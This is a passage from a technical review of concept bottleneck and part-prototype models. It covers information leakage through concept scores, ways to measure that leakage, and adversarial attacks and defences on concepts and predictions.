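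People shown Grad-CAM heat maps from an ordinary network accepted 67.2% of wrong predictions, so prototypes weren't unusually misleading. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises the design of these studies, arguing that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that sorting the prototypes by class and hiding their scores misrepresents the way many of these networks reach a decision.

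*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of concept bottleneck models with 705 participants in total. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's prediction, some saw the prediction with six concepts, and some saw both and could change the concepts.

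Participants who could change concepts changed wrong ones more often than correct ones. On the birds, they changed 33% of wrongly detected concepts and 5% of correct ones. On the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. People can therefore tell right concepts from wrong ones to some extent, but they left two-thirds of the wrong bird concepts unchanged. About a third of the participants never changed anything. If mistakes were spread evenly across participants, the others corrected roughly half of the wrong bird concepts they saw. Some participants may also have noticed a mistake and chosen their own answer without correcting the concept.

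The birds that the model misclassified are the most relevant to catching a manipulated prediction. Participants with interactive concepts chose the right species for 60% of these birds, and those who used the feature at least once did so for 65%. The overall averages imply about 55% for people who saw only the prediction and about 70% for people who had no help from the model. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they are what one would expect if wrong predictions mislead people and the concepts partly offset this effect.

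The bird study also gave people favourable conditions. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. Nobody was trying to deceive the participants. With a model that has 112 concepts, an attacker could pick the ones that are hardest to see or that a user is least likely to scroll down to.

Medical concepts need an expert to check them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images with a model that scored 22 clinical concepts. The model diagnosed seven of the images correctly. Seven participants changed at least one concept, making 93 changes in total, 14 of which changed the model's prediction. Across this study and a larger one in which lay people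 played blackjack, the ability to change concepts often increased trust in the model, sometimes wrongly, and didn't significantly improve accuracy. The study of experts had no group that worked without the model or without concepts, so it can't show whether the concepts helped them catch the model's mistakes.

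## What concept scores carry besides their concepts

A list of concepts can be correct without explaining the prediction. American crows and fish crows look almost identical, so suppose that a bird model's concept labels are the same for both, including "black wing". The model scores "black wing" at 0.91 for an American crow and 0.97 for a fish crow. Both scores are right, but the class layer can still separate the species if it computes the log-odds of "fish crow" from the score p as

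$$100\,p - 94$$

A black-wing score of 0.97 gives a logit of +3, or a 95% probability of fish crow, while a score of 0.91 gives −3, or a 95% probability of American crow. In both cases the user sees "black wing: present", which is true but supports either answer equally well.

The difference between 0.91 and 0.97 is leakage, which can also make interventions cause errors. If the user confirms that the American crow's wings are black and sets the score to 1, the log-odds of fish crow rise to +6 and the model predicts fish crow with near certainty.

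### Why training produces leakage

Joint training encourages this trick. If both species scored 0.97, the class layer could do no better than chance at separating them, and the class loss would be 0.69 per photograph. Lowering the American crow's score to 0.91 adds 0.06 to its concept loss and cuts the class loss to 0.05. The decrease in class loss is ten times the weighted increase in concept loss at a concept weight of λ = 1, and a thousand times at λ = 0.01.

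The relation between two scores can also carry the information. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, but the class layer can distinguish them by comparing the two scores.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the difference between the crows. A hard model can then signal the species only by getting a concept wrong, which raises the concept loss more and which a user might notice. If the class loss still trains the concept layer, the model may still learn to make some of these errors because they lower the total loss. With 112 concepts, one error per bird lowers average concept accuracy by less than a percentage point. Independent training doesn't reward such errors, because it trains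 the class layer on the true concept labels instead of the predicted ones.

### Leakage without joint training

Leakage also occurs under sequential training, even though the class loss never reaches the concept scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and their labels gave no information about the task. A class layer trained on the soft scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without leakage.

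A soft "is a 4" score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the score partly describes a digit's shape even when none of the images is a 4. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

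Concept scores can carry other information even when the concepts mean nothing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made up to 100 concepts by repeatedly splitting the space of images in two at random and labeling one side "present". The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from 0/1 labels | Accuracy from soft scores |
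|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores did better every time, but the 0/1 labels also became useful, because enough yes-or-no answers, even to meaningless questions, narrow down what the image is. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the definition. The scores contain nothing beyond the labels, so comparing the two would show no leakage, but a person reading the answers would still learn nothing about why the model chose "even".

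With few concepts, thresholding the scores can completely remove the extra information they carry. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also used data whose concept labels were uninformative by design. It found that soft scores gave high accuracy and that thresholding them brought accuracy back down to about 50%.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the class depends on whether at least two are present, and trained a joint model on only two of them. The model predicted the class with an AUC of 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A network given the true values of the same two concepts reached 0.875. Each of the joint model's two concept scores contained enough information about the third concept to predict it with an AUC of about 0.75.

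Adding a third, unlabelled unit to hold the missing concept didn't help, because the unit didn't learn that concept consistently across training runs and sometimes absorbed information about the other two. Concept whitening, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated, also failed, since uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

### The same concept accuracy with more leakage

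Havasi and colleagues measured the effect using bird photographs. They counted a concept prediction as correct only if all 112 concepts were right, which is much stricter than the usual average.

| | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
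| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1% figure at the lowest λ is the most striking, but it looks worse than it is. Koh and colleagues' model with that concept weight got only about 3% of concepts wrong on average, and three or four errors on nearly every bird are enough to produce the 0.1%. The step from λ = 1 to λ = 0.1 is more worrying. Species accuracy rose by seven points while concept accuracy stayed the same, so someone checking only the concepts would not have noticed any change.

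The autoregressive model in the last row is their remedy. It predicts the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts already predicted, so it can learn that an animal with scales doesn't have fur. The class layer receives only zeros and ones. The model recovered most of the accuracy that hard models usually lose, but took about five times as long to train as a soft model. The comparison is imperfect because the hard models used a small neural network as their class layer, while the soft ones used a linear layer.

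Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units to compensate for incomplete concept lists. When they withheld some of the bird concepts, the hard model with this channel matched the soft joint model's accuracy. They conclude that the channel carries the information the soft model would have leaked. Because the channel is separate, a developer can measure how much the model relies on it or make predictions without it.

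### Whether a wing score depends on the wing

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, first looked at how much information a single score can hold by training knee models with one concept instead of ten. Predicting the arthritis grade from that concept's true value gave an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten, so a score labelled as one clinical finding carried nearly everything the model needed to predict the grade. Sequential and independent models had errors much closer to those obtained from the true concept values.

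Margeloiu and colleagues then used saliency maps to check which pixels affected each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and three saliency methods failed to highlight the leg for "leg color". The same happened in independent models, so the class loss can't be the only cause. They reasonably suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models.

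*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* changes irrelevant parts of the input instead of using saliency maps. Using three measures of this kind, it found that many concept models in practical use react to features that should not matter. The problem is hard to blame on saliency methods alone, given this result and the heat maps and altered birds from Alshami and colleagues.

A simpler explanation is that the bird data labels attributes by species, so a model can recognise a crow from any cue and then output the crow's list of attributes without locating its wing. The results on the altered birds also suggested this.

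A model that identified the species and then looked up its attribute list would keep a high concept accuracy even when it got the species wrong, because birds that are easy to confuse share most of their attributes. It would match the joint model of Koh and colleagues, with a species error of 19.9% and a concept error of 3.1%, if the species it confused differed on about 17 of the 112 attributes. The two error rates are therefore consistent with the joint model working this way, though they don't prove it. The autoregressive model's nearly equal scores of 81.4% and 81.7% raise the same suspicion, since getting all 112 species-level labels right amounts to producing one species' complete list.

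### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy misses leakage, and a drop in accuracy after interventions reveals only some of it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a direct measure based on mutual information, I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H. For the predicted score p_j of concept j, its true label c_j and the class y, the concepts-task leakage is

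$$\text{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(p_j;\,y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_j;\,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the crow example, with equally many birds of each species, H(y) is one bit. The true label is "present" for both species, so it carries no information about the species and the second term is 0. The score is always 0.97 or 0.91, which identifies the species, so the first term and the leakage are both 1. After rounding, both terms are 0. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts to test whether one score contains too much information about another.

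Both measures stayed close to zero for hard, independently trained models, as they should. On the bird dataset, the accuracy that models lost when they received true concepts had a correlation of 0.72 with concepts-task leakage and 0.67 with interconcept leakage. The correlation was 0.44 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which also gave clearly nonzero values for hard models. On skin lesions, the new measures had lower correlations of 0.49 and 0.41.

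Parisini and colleagues also found pairs of models that look identical on ordinary tests. Two joint models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01, both had perfect concept and class accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with λ at 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the model with λ at 0.01 scored 67 percentage points below a class layer trained on true concepts.

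Leakage had four causes in their experiments: a low concept weight λ, scores that can hold more detail than the labels, missing concepts, and a class layer too simple for the task. Raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it in soft models, and values above about 10 can make training fail.

Concepts-task leakage looks at one score at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the scores together:

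$$I(y;\, p \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid p, c)$$

To estimate this, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the predicted scores, then compare their losses. For the crows, the losses would be 0.69 and about 0.05 if the second classifier did as well as the class layer above. The estimates tracked the amount of leakage that Makonnen and colleagues had built into synthetic data, but they were sometimes negative, even though leakage cannot be negative in theory.

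On the standard bird data, this leakage measure can't detect a model that recognises the species and looks up its attributes. The 112 species-level labels identify the species almost perfectly, so H(y | c), the upper limit on leakage, is close to zero. Detecting this fault requires labels that describe each individual photograph.

### Recent remedies

The penalty that Galliamov and colleagues put on information about the image cut the Oracle Impurity Score of a soft joint bird model from 4.69 to 2.01. When the most predictive half of the concepts was removed, the penalty cut the score only from 16.29 to 13.26, so it doesn't make up for an incomplete concept list. These results call for caution because Parisini and colleagues found the Oracle Impurity Score unreliable. Galliamov and colleagues also estimated how much information the concept scores kept about the image, and the ordinary models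 had kept less than the penalised ones, the opposite of what the penalty is meant to do. The improvement in interventions may be real, but its cause is unclear.

Park passes only zeros and ones to the class layer and tries to recover the lost accuracy by predicting the concepts together. The model first estimates which of several typical combinations of concepts the image shows, such as "black wings and a black body", and uses this estimate to predict each concept. It identified the bird species correctly 72.4% of the time, about five points more than the standard soft and hard models, and Park reports that it doesn't leak. But the method is designed so that a black crown raises the score for a black throat, which means the throat score depends partly on other parts of the bird. This is sensible if the throat is hidden.

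For models that collapse into a single linear classifier, Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step inside the concept layer, so that the choice of concepts affects accuracy again. This step can't prevent leakage in general, because the networks that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on random concepts were already nonlinear and still leaked.

### What a correct list leaves open

Leakage undermines the assumption that a concept model's list of concepts will name any shortcut it still uses. Suppose that one hospital supplies most of the severe arthritis cases, and a model learns to score "bone spur" slightly higher on that hospital's X-rays. A radiologist who sees a bone spur in the image will also find it on the list. But the list doesn't show that the score partly reflects which hospital the X-ray came from, even though this may have determined the grade.

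An attacker can exploit the same gap. Moving the crow's score from 0.97 to 0.91 changes the predicted species without changing any concept from present to absent, so a person who compares the concept list with the photograph finds no mistake. Baniecki and Biecek's argument that people could spot a backdoor this way therefore holds only if the concepts are accurate and their scores contain little other information.

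Hard scores and independent training come closest to providing this. To change the class without altering such a model's parameters, an attacker must flip at least one displayed concept, which someone might notice. Labels for each photograph would help ensure that the concepts describe what is visible. However, these choices usually reduce accuracy, and the most accurate models are often built the opposite way. In concept embedding models, which pass vectors instead of single scores, the displayed concepts can't have had much effect on the bird classifications. Parisini and colleagues point out that these models kept essentially the same accuracy on the birds after losing up to 90% of their concepts.

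*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent model classified species with 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as good (an AUC of 93.7%, against 93.9% for the independent model).

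The second model also responded well to corrections because an extra loss term trained it to predict the class with every concept set to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest class-layer weights for each species in the two models and found that, on average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts. The overlap was 4.5 between two independent models trained from different random starts, and 2.0 when the second model was trained without the extra term. The non-leaky model's explanation is also incomplete, which may be a reason to choose the more accurate model.

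This argument is good for a user who mainly wants accuracy and a partial explanation, but much weaker where security matters. The five largest weights don't show how much 500 smaller ones add up to, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from something other than the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to answer them.

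Useful leakage also has to survive interventions, since otherwise each correction would destroy information that the model needs. If it does, the unlabelled units could still determine the class even after a user sets every concept to its true value.

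## Small changes to the image: attacks on concepts and on classes

An attacker who controls only the image can try to change the class that a concept bottleneck model predicts, or keep the class the same and change the concepts displayed with it. In the second case, a radiologist might see the correct arthritis grade together with a large bone spur that isn't in the knee. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* that such a false finding could lead to expensive drugs or even surgery.

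### Changing the concepts while the class stays fixed

Many combinations of concept scores give the same class, so the attack can change the scores without changing the class. Suppose the three-concept bird model from earlier receives a clear photograph of a male cardinal. The table shows what happens if a perturbation erases the red breast, or erases it and also adds a black wing.

| | Original | Red breast erased | Red breast erased, black wing added |
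|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Red breast | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cardinal's lead over crow | 5.40 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| **Probability of cardinal** | **99.6%** | **93%** | **73%** |

In the last column the model reports a bird with black wings and no red breast, and still answers "cardinal".

Sinha and colleagues write the attack as an optimisation problem. If p(x) = σ(g(f(x))) is the list of concept probabilities, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

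$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; D\bigl(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max h(p(x+\delta)) = \arg\max h(p(x))$$

Here D is the number of targeted concepts that have switched between "present" and "absent". An erasure attack targets concepts the model predicts as present, an introduction attack targets those it predicts as absent, and a confounding attack targets both at once.

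The count D has no useful gradient, because it doesn't change until a score crosses the threshold. The practical attack therefore works on the scores themselves. Leaving aside some details of the weighting, it changes the pixels in small steps to increase

$$\alpha \, s_y(x+\delta) + \beta \sum_{j \in T} d_j \, p_j(x+\delta)$$

where s_y is the score of the originally predicted class, T is the set of targeted concepts, and d_j is −1 for a concept to erase and +1 for one to introduce. The α term holds the class in place while the β term moves the concepts. The attack stops if the class changes or the perturbation reaches its limit.

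Sinha and colleagues tested these attacks on the bird photographs, the knee X-rays and ConceptMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with twelve concepts. Ten of the concepts represent the digits, and the other two represent straight and curved lines. The team drew 500 test images from each dataset and skipped those on which the model already performed poorly. For erasure, they attacked each present concept separately. Knee concepts are graded, so they counted an attack on one as successful if its value moved by more than 2.

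| Share of concepts erased | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

(Hybrid training fits the concepts alone for the first half of training and everything together for the second half.)

The introduction attack kept 92% of the joint bird model's original concepts and added false ones equal to 33% of the original number. Confounding did the most damage, leaving only 20% of all the concepts in the old and new lists common to both. If the two lists were equally long, they would share a third of their entries.

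Without the β term, the attack erased only 1% of the bird concepts and none of the knee concepts. A model's accuracy under an ordinary attack on the class is therefore a poor guide to whether its concepts are safe.

It's hard to tell how small these perturbations were. The limit ε was 0.2 for the birds, 30 for the digits and 10 for the knees. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as the formal problem assumes, a person would probably see a change of 0.2, and the other two limits are larger than the whole range. A thousand steps of 0.0001 can move a pixel by at most 0.1, so raising the bird limit from 0.2 to 0.4 should have made no difference, yet it increased the success rate from 65% to 99%. The results are good evidence that an attacker can change concepts independently of the class, but not that imperceptible changes are enough to do it.

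### Are jointly trained concepts more exposed?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training leaves concepts more vulnerable to small image changes than sequential training does. They expected this because a jointly trained concept score is more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the class. The evidence on leakage makes that plausible, since a "black wing" score that also encodes the species is affected by more of the image.

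The reported results only partly support this conclusion. The gap in erasure is clear on the digits, but on the birds it is ten points, with a spread between runs of 7 points for the joint model and 4 for the sequential one. The introduction attack on the birds gives 33% against 30%, a difference that could easily be noise. On the knees the ranking is reversed, since the confounding attack moved the sequential model's concepts by 1.06 on average and the joint model's by 0.57.

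The joint bird model was also unusually weak. Its concept weight was 0.001, a tenth of the value Koh and colleagues chose, and it got 13% of its concepts wrong, compared with 7% for the sequential model. Koh and colleagues' joint and sequential models both got about 3% wrong. Some of the joint model's extra vulnerability may come from the low concept weight, and a joint model with better-trained concepts might resist attacks about as well as a sequential one.

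### Training against concept attacks

The defence in the table, robust concept learning, is adversarial training applied to concept predictions. For each batch, it alters the images to maximise the concept loss, then trains on the usual losses plus the concept loss on the altered images.

With hybrid training, the defence cut erasure on the bird images from 59% to 23%. It also raised the species error from 21% to 28% and the concept error from 11% to 18%, which are large increases for a model meant to display correct concepts. On the knee images, the grade error rose from 0.40 to 0.45, but the concept error fell slightly.

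Although the attack computed its gradients on the defended model, it was not redesigned to get around the defence, and the knee result looks too good. Doubling the limit on the perturbation raised the success rate against the undefended model from 62% to 74%, but against the defended one it stayed at 1%. A large enough perturbation should defeat any model, so a constant success rate can mean that the attack is failing to find perturbations that would work. The bird result is more believable because the success rate rose from 23% to 36% as the limit went from 0.2 to 0.5.

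### Attacks on the class

In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) instead measured how often the model still predicted the right class under attack. They compared sequential and joint models with ordinary networks of the same shape trained only on class labels. Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual white-box method, which changes the pixels in repeated small steps along the gradient.

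On the birds, the ordinary network was more accurate on clean photographs and under the weakest attacks (ε from 0.0005 to 0.001). Under stronger attacks, the sequential model was ahead. At ε = 0.005, it was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network and 9.0 points more accurate than the joint model. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.005 is a little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On the handwritten digits, the sequential model led the ordinary network by 3.7 points.

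The advantage disappeared with adversarial training. The adversarially trained ordinary network beat the bottleneck models by about 9% on the birds, and was more robust to attack strengths not used in training. Rasheed and colleagues then ran two other attacks on the adversarially trained models. Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. The ordinary network did better against both on the birds, while the digit results were mixed. So the evidence for sequential models comes mainly from undefended models and one kind of attack.

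They also offer a theoretical argument, in which they measure a model's vulnerability by the size of the gradient of its output with respect to the image. They use the chain rule to split this gradient into a factor for the concepts and a factor for the class. They argue that the product must be smaller than in an ordinary network because concepts filter out irrelevant variation. But the chain rule splits an ordinary network's gradient in the same way, and nothing in the derivation makes either factor smaller when the middle layer represents named concepts. Leakage also contradicts the assumption that concepts carry only relevant information.

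The attack followed the class loss back through the concept layer of the real model, but that isn't always enough. If a model passes probabilities to its class layer, very confident concept scores let almost no gradient through, and PGD may fail on images where a successful perturbation exists. An attacker could target the concept logits instead. Rasheed and colleagues report no attack aimed at the concepts and no black-box attack, either of which might have exposed the problem. I would not treat their result as a property of concept bottlenecks until someone has tried such attacks.

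### Attacks on the concept scores themselves

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, starts from the concept scores instead of the pixels and asks how far they must move before the class changes. With a linear class layer, the answer has a closed form. If v_y and v_t are the weights of the current class and a target class, and m is the current class's lead, the shortest change that produces a tie is

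$$\delta_c = \frac{m}{\|v_t - v_y\|^2}\,(v_t - v_y), \qquad \|\delta_c\| = \frac{m}{\|v_t - v_y\|}$$

For the clear cardinal above, the lead is 5.4 and the weights differ by (3, −5, −2), which has length 6.16. The shortest change has length 5.4/6.16 = 0.88, and it moves the scores from 0.05, 0.95 and 0.90 to about 0.48, 0.24 and 0.62.

The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a training-loss term that rewards a longer δ_c. Sridhar tested it on 15 of the 200 bird species, using 312 attributes and a ResNet-18 encoder.

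| Weight of the SPECTRA term | Species accuracy | Reported length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

One model reached 14.30 and lost about two points of accuracy, while another reached 4,249 and lost more than ten. Sridhar combines the two models' figures in summarising this as an increase from 0.46 to over 4,200 with a 2.2% loss in accuracy.

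The larger lengths also can't be distances to the nearest change of class, as they appear to be. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores are more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. A model that assigns different species to different photographs must therefore have a change of class within 17.7 of every photograph's scores. Even a length of 14.30 would be equivalent to switching 204 of the 312 scores from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

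A likely explanation is that the algorithm's default solution puts the target class ahead of every other class by the same tiny amount. An attacker only needs the target class to be ahead by any amount, so the default solution can be far longer than the shortest one. Training can then lengthen the default solution without making a real attack harder.

The defence's effect on pixel attacks is also unclear. Sridhar proves that to change the concept scores by δ_c, an attacker must change the image by at least ‖δ_c‖/L, where L limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. The guarantee may not improve if training also increases L, which the experiments don't measure. Pixel attacks are shown on only two photographs, and in both the standard model changed its answer while the SPECTRA model didn't. SPECTRA may help, but this evidence is too weak to rely on.

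### Generated images and two kinds of change

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They used an image generator that turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Partway through, the generator represents the picture as a set of concepts, each present or absent. This let them alter a picture by adding noise to the latent code, or by flipping some of the concepts before the generator finished the picture.

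Both kinds of change happen in the generator. A concept flip here produces a picture of a different bird, whereas Sridhar's attack overwrites a score inside the classifier, so an ordinary network can be tested on it too. Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which adds concepts to an already trained network, in this case the same ResNet-50 with its weights frozen. They used only pictures on which the two models agreed and counted how often each model's answer changed.

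With 15 bird concepts, the bottleneck model changed its answer slightly more often at every strength:

| Random change to the picture | Standard network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| One concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |

After correction for multiple tests, only the difference at five flips was statistically significant. A changed answer isn't always a mistake. If the generator gives a crow a red breast, "crow" may no longer be the best answer, and a model that ignored the change would be worse.

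On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes and 18 attributes, the two models' predictions changed only 6.2% and 6.1% of the time, even with ten concepts flipped.

### Certified radii

Random changes can miss the worst case, so Zhang and colleagues also computed certified radii. A certified radius is a distance within which no change at all can alter the answer. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of the same input and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small shift of the input can't overturn it. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the radius is

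$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where p_A and p_B are the shares of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.128. Because the shares are estimates from 1,000 noisy versions, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. It applies to the smoothed classifier and to distances in the latent code, not to pixels.

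The standard network had a larger average radius on the birds at all four noise levels, for example 0.103 against 0.092 at σ = 0.10. On the original RIVAL-10 task, the two models' average radii were practically identical.

A similar method certifies how many concepts can be flipped without changing a prediction. On RIVAL-10, with a 20% chance of flipping each concept, the certified number averaged 3.0 for the standard network and 3.1 for the bottleneck model. On the bird dataset, it averaged below 0.01 for both, so almost no prediction had a guarantee against even one flip.

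### Directed attacks through the generator

The result most favourable to the bottleneck came from APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Zhang and colleagues attacked the generator and classifier together, starting from generated bird images for which both models predicted the reference label.

| Accuracy under attack | Standard network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
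| Latent code, ε = 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code, ε = 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concepts, ε = 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concepts, ε = 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck model withstood attacks on the latent code better than the standard network did, but it was more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts. Zhang and colleagues think the bottleneck acts as a filter against changes to the latent code but gives attacks on the concepts a new target. Smoothing helped both models, raising accuracy under the stronger latent attack to 16.5% for the standard network and 33.5% for the bottleneck model.

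This partly reconciles the earlier papers. Sinha and colleagues attacked the concept predictions and measured the effect on them, whereas Rasheed and colleagues did the same for the class prediction. Both results can be true because a model can still predict the right species when many of its concept predictions are wrong.

The reconciliation is incomplete, though, because in the tests on latent noise the bottleneck model did worse under random changes and had smaller certified radii, yet did better under a directed attack. One possible reason is that the attack found less useful gradients in the bottleneck model, a doubt that also applies to the PGD results on real birds. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a stress test and not a head-to-head comparison, which seems right.

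The effect also depends on the task and the network. When the researchers added ten classes similar to the original RIVAL-10 classes, latent noise of size 0.3 changed 8.0% of the ResNet-50's answers and 6.1% of the bottleneck model's. Based on results like this, they suggest that bottlenecks are most useful when classes resemble each other. But with DenseNet-161 in place of ResNet-50, the same noise changed 6.7% of the standard network's answers and 10.0% of the bottleneck model's. The bottleneck also gave no advantage under random changes on the bird species, which are very similar to one another. Adding concepts didn't consistently help either. With ten flips, the bottleneck model was slightly more stable than the standard network when it had 27 concepts and slightly less stable when it had 36.

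Generated pictures let researchers change one thing at a time, but a real photograph may contain details that the generator never produces. An attacker who can edit pixels can also make pictures that the generator can't produce. The encoder was frozen, so the experiments don't cover models whose encoders learned from concept labels, as in the original design. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

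### Prototype networks under the same kind of pressure

Prototype networks are vulnerable to ordinary attacks on the class. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020) attacked ProtoPNet on photographs of cars, using three encoders. The strongest PGD attack reduced accuracy from 84.5–88.3% to 0–3.4%. Two black-box attacks were weaker, leaving accuracy at 26.5–45.0% under one and 70.6–75.5% under the other.

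The image regions that part-prototype networks give as explanations can also move, as in the head-on-stomach experiment. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) define a stability score to measure this in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. For each prototype, they find the labelled body parts inside its best-matching region, add noise to the image, and check whether the best-matching region still contains the same parts. The score is the share of cases in which it does, averaged over all prototypes. They use both random noise and a PGD attack on the prototype's heat map.

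Two proposed changes to ProtoPNet produced a network with higher stability and accuracy than earlier designs. One trains the deep features to keep the spatial layout of the shallow ones, so that a feature vector describes the patch at its own position. The other lets only a class's own prototypes count towards its score. Across the networks tested, those with more stable prototypes tended to be more accurate.

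*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) applied low-level changes to images and found that PIP-Net had the most stable prototypes, in both location and score. But Baniecki and Biecek planted their backdoors in PIP-Net, so this stability does not protect against an attacker who can retrain the model. The same evaluation found that pruning ProtoPNet made its remaining prototypes somewhat more stable but did not make its predictions more robust.

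*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* tested an attack more like concept introduction. The attacker makes a recording's features resemble a randomly chosen prototype. Training against attacks on the class output protected the prototypes better than training against attacks on the features themselves. The defence by Sinha and colleagues trains against concept attacks directly, and nobody seems to have checked whether training against class attacks would protect concepts better.

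In text classification, prototype networks have resisted attacks better than ordinary networks. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, added a prototype layer to three language models and attacked them by replacing words or altering characters. The prototype versions had a lower attack success rate in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For example, one word-replacement attack against BERT on news articles succeeded 88.8% of the time without prototypes and 70.5% with them. However, all the attacks were black-box, and training on altered texts generally helped more than the prototypes did. The study included no concept bottleneck model.

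The closest test to a direct comparison of the two families is Zhang and colleagues' test of PixPNet, a prototype network that ties each prototype to a localised part of the image. They tested it with their bird generator, and its predictions changed more often than the ResNet's in all four settings they report, for example 28.7% against 24.0% under the weaker latent noise. They also report smoothed accuracy and average certified radius for all three models.

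| Latent noise σ | Standard network | Bottleneck model | PixPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.4%, radius 0.075 | 84.9%, radius 0.067 | 88.9%, radius 0.055 |
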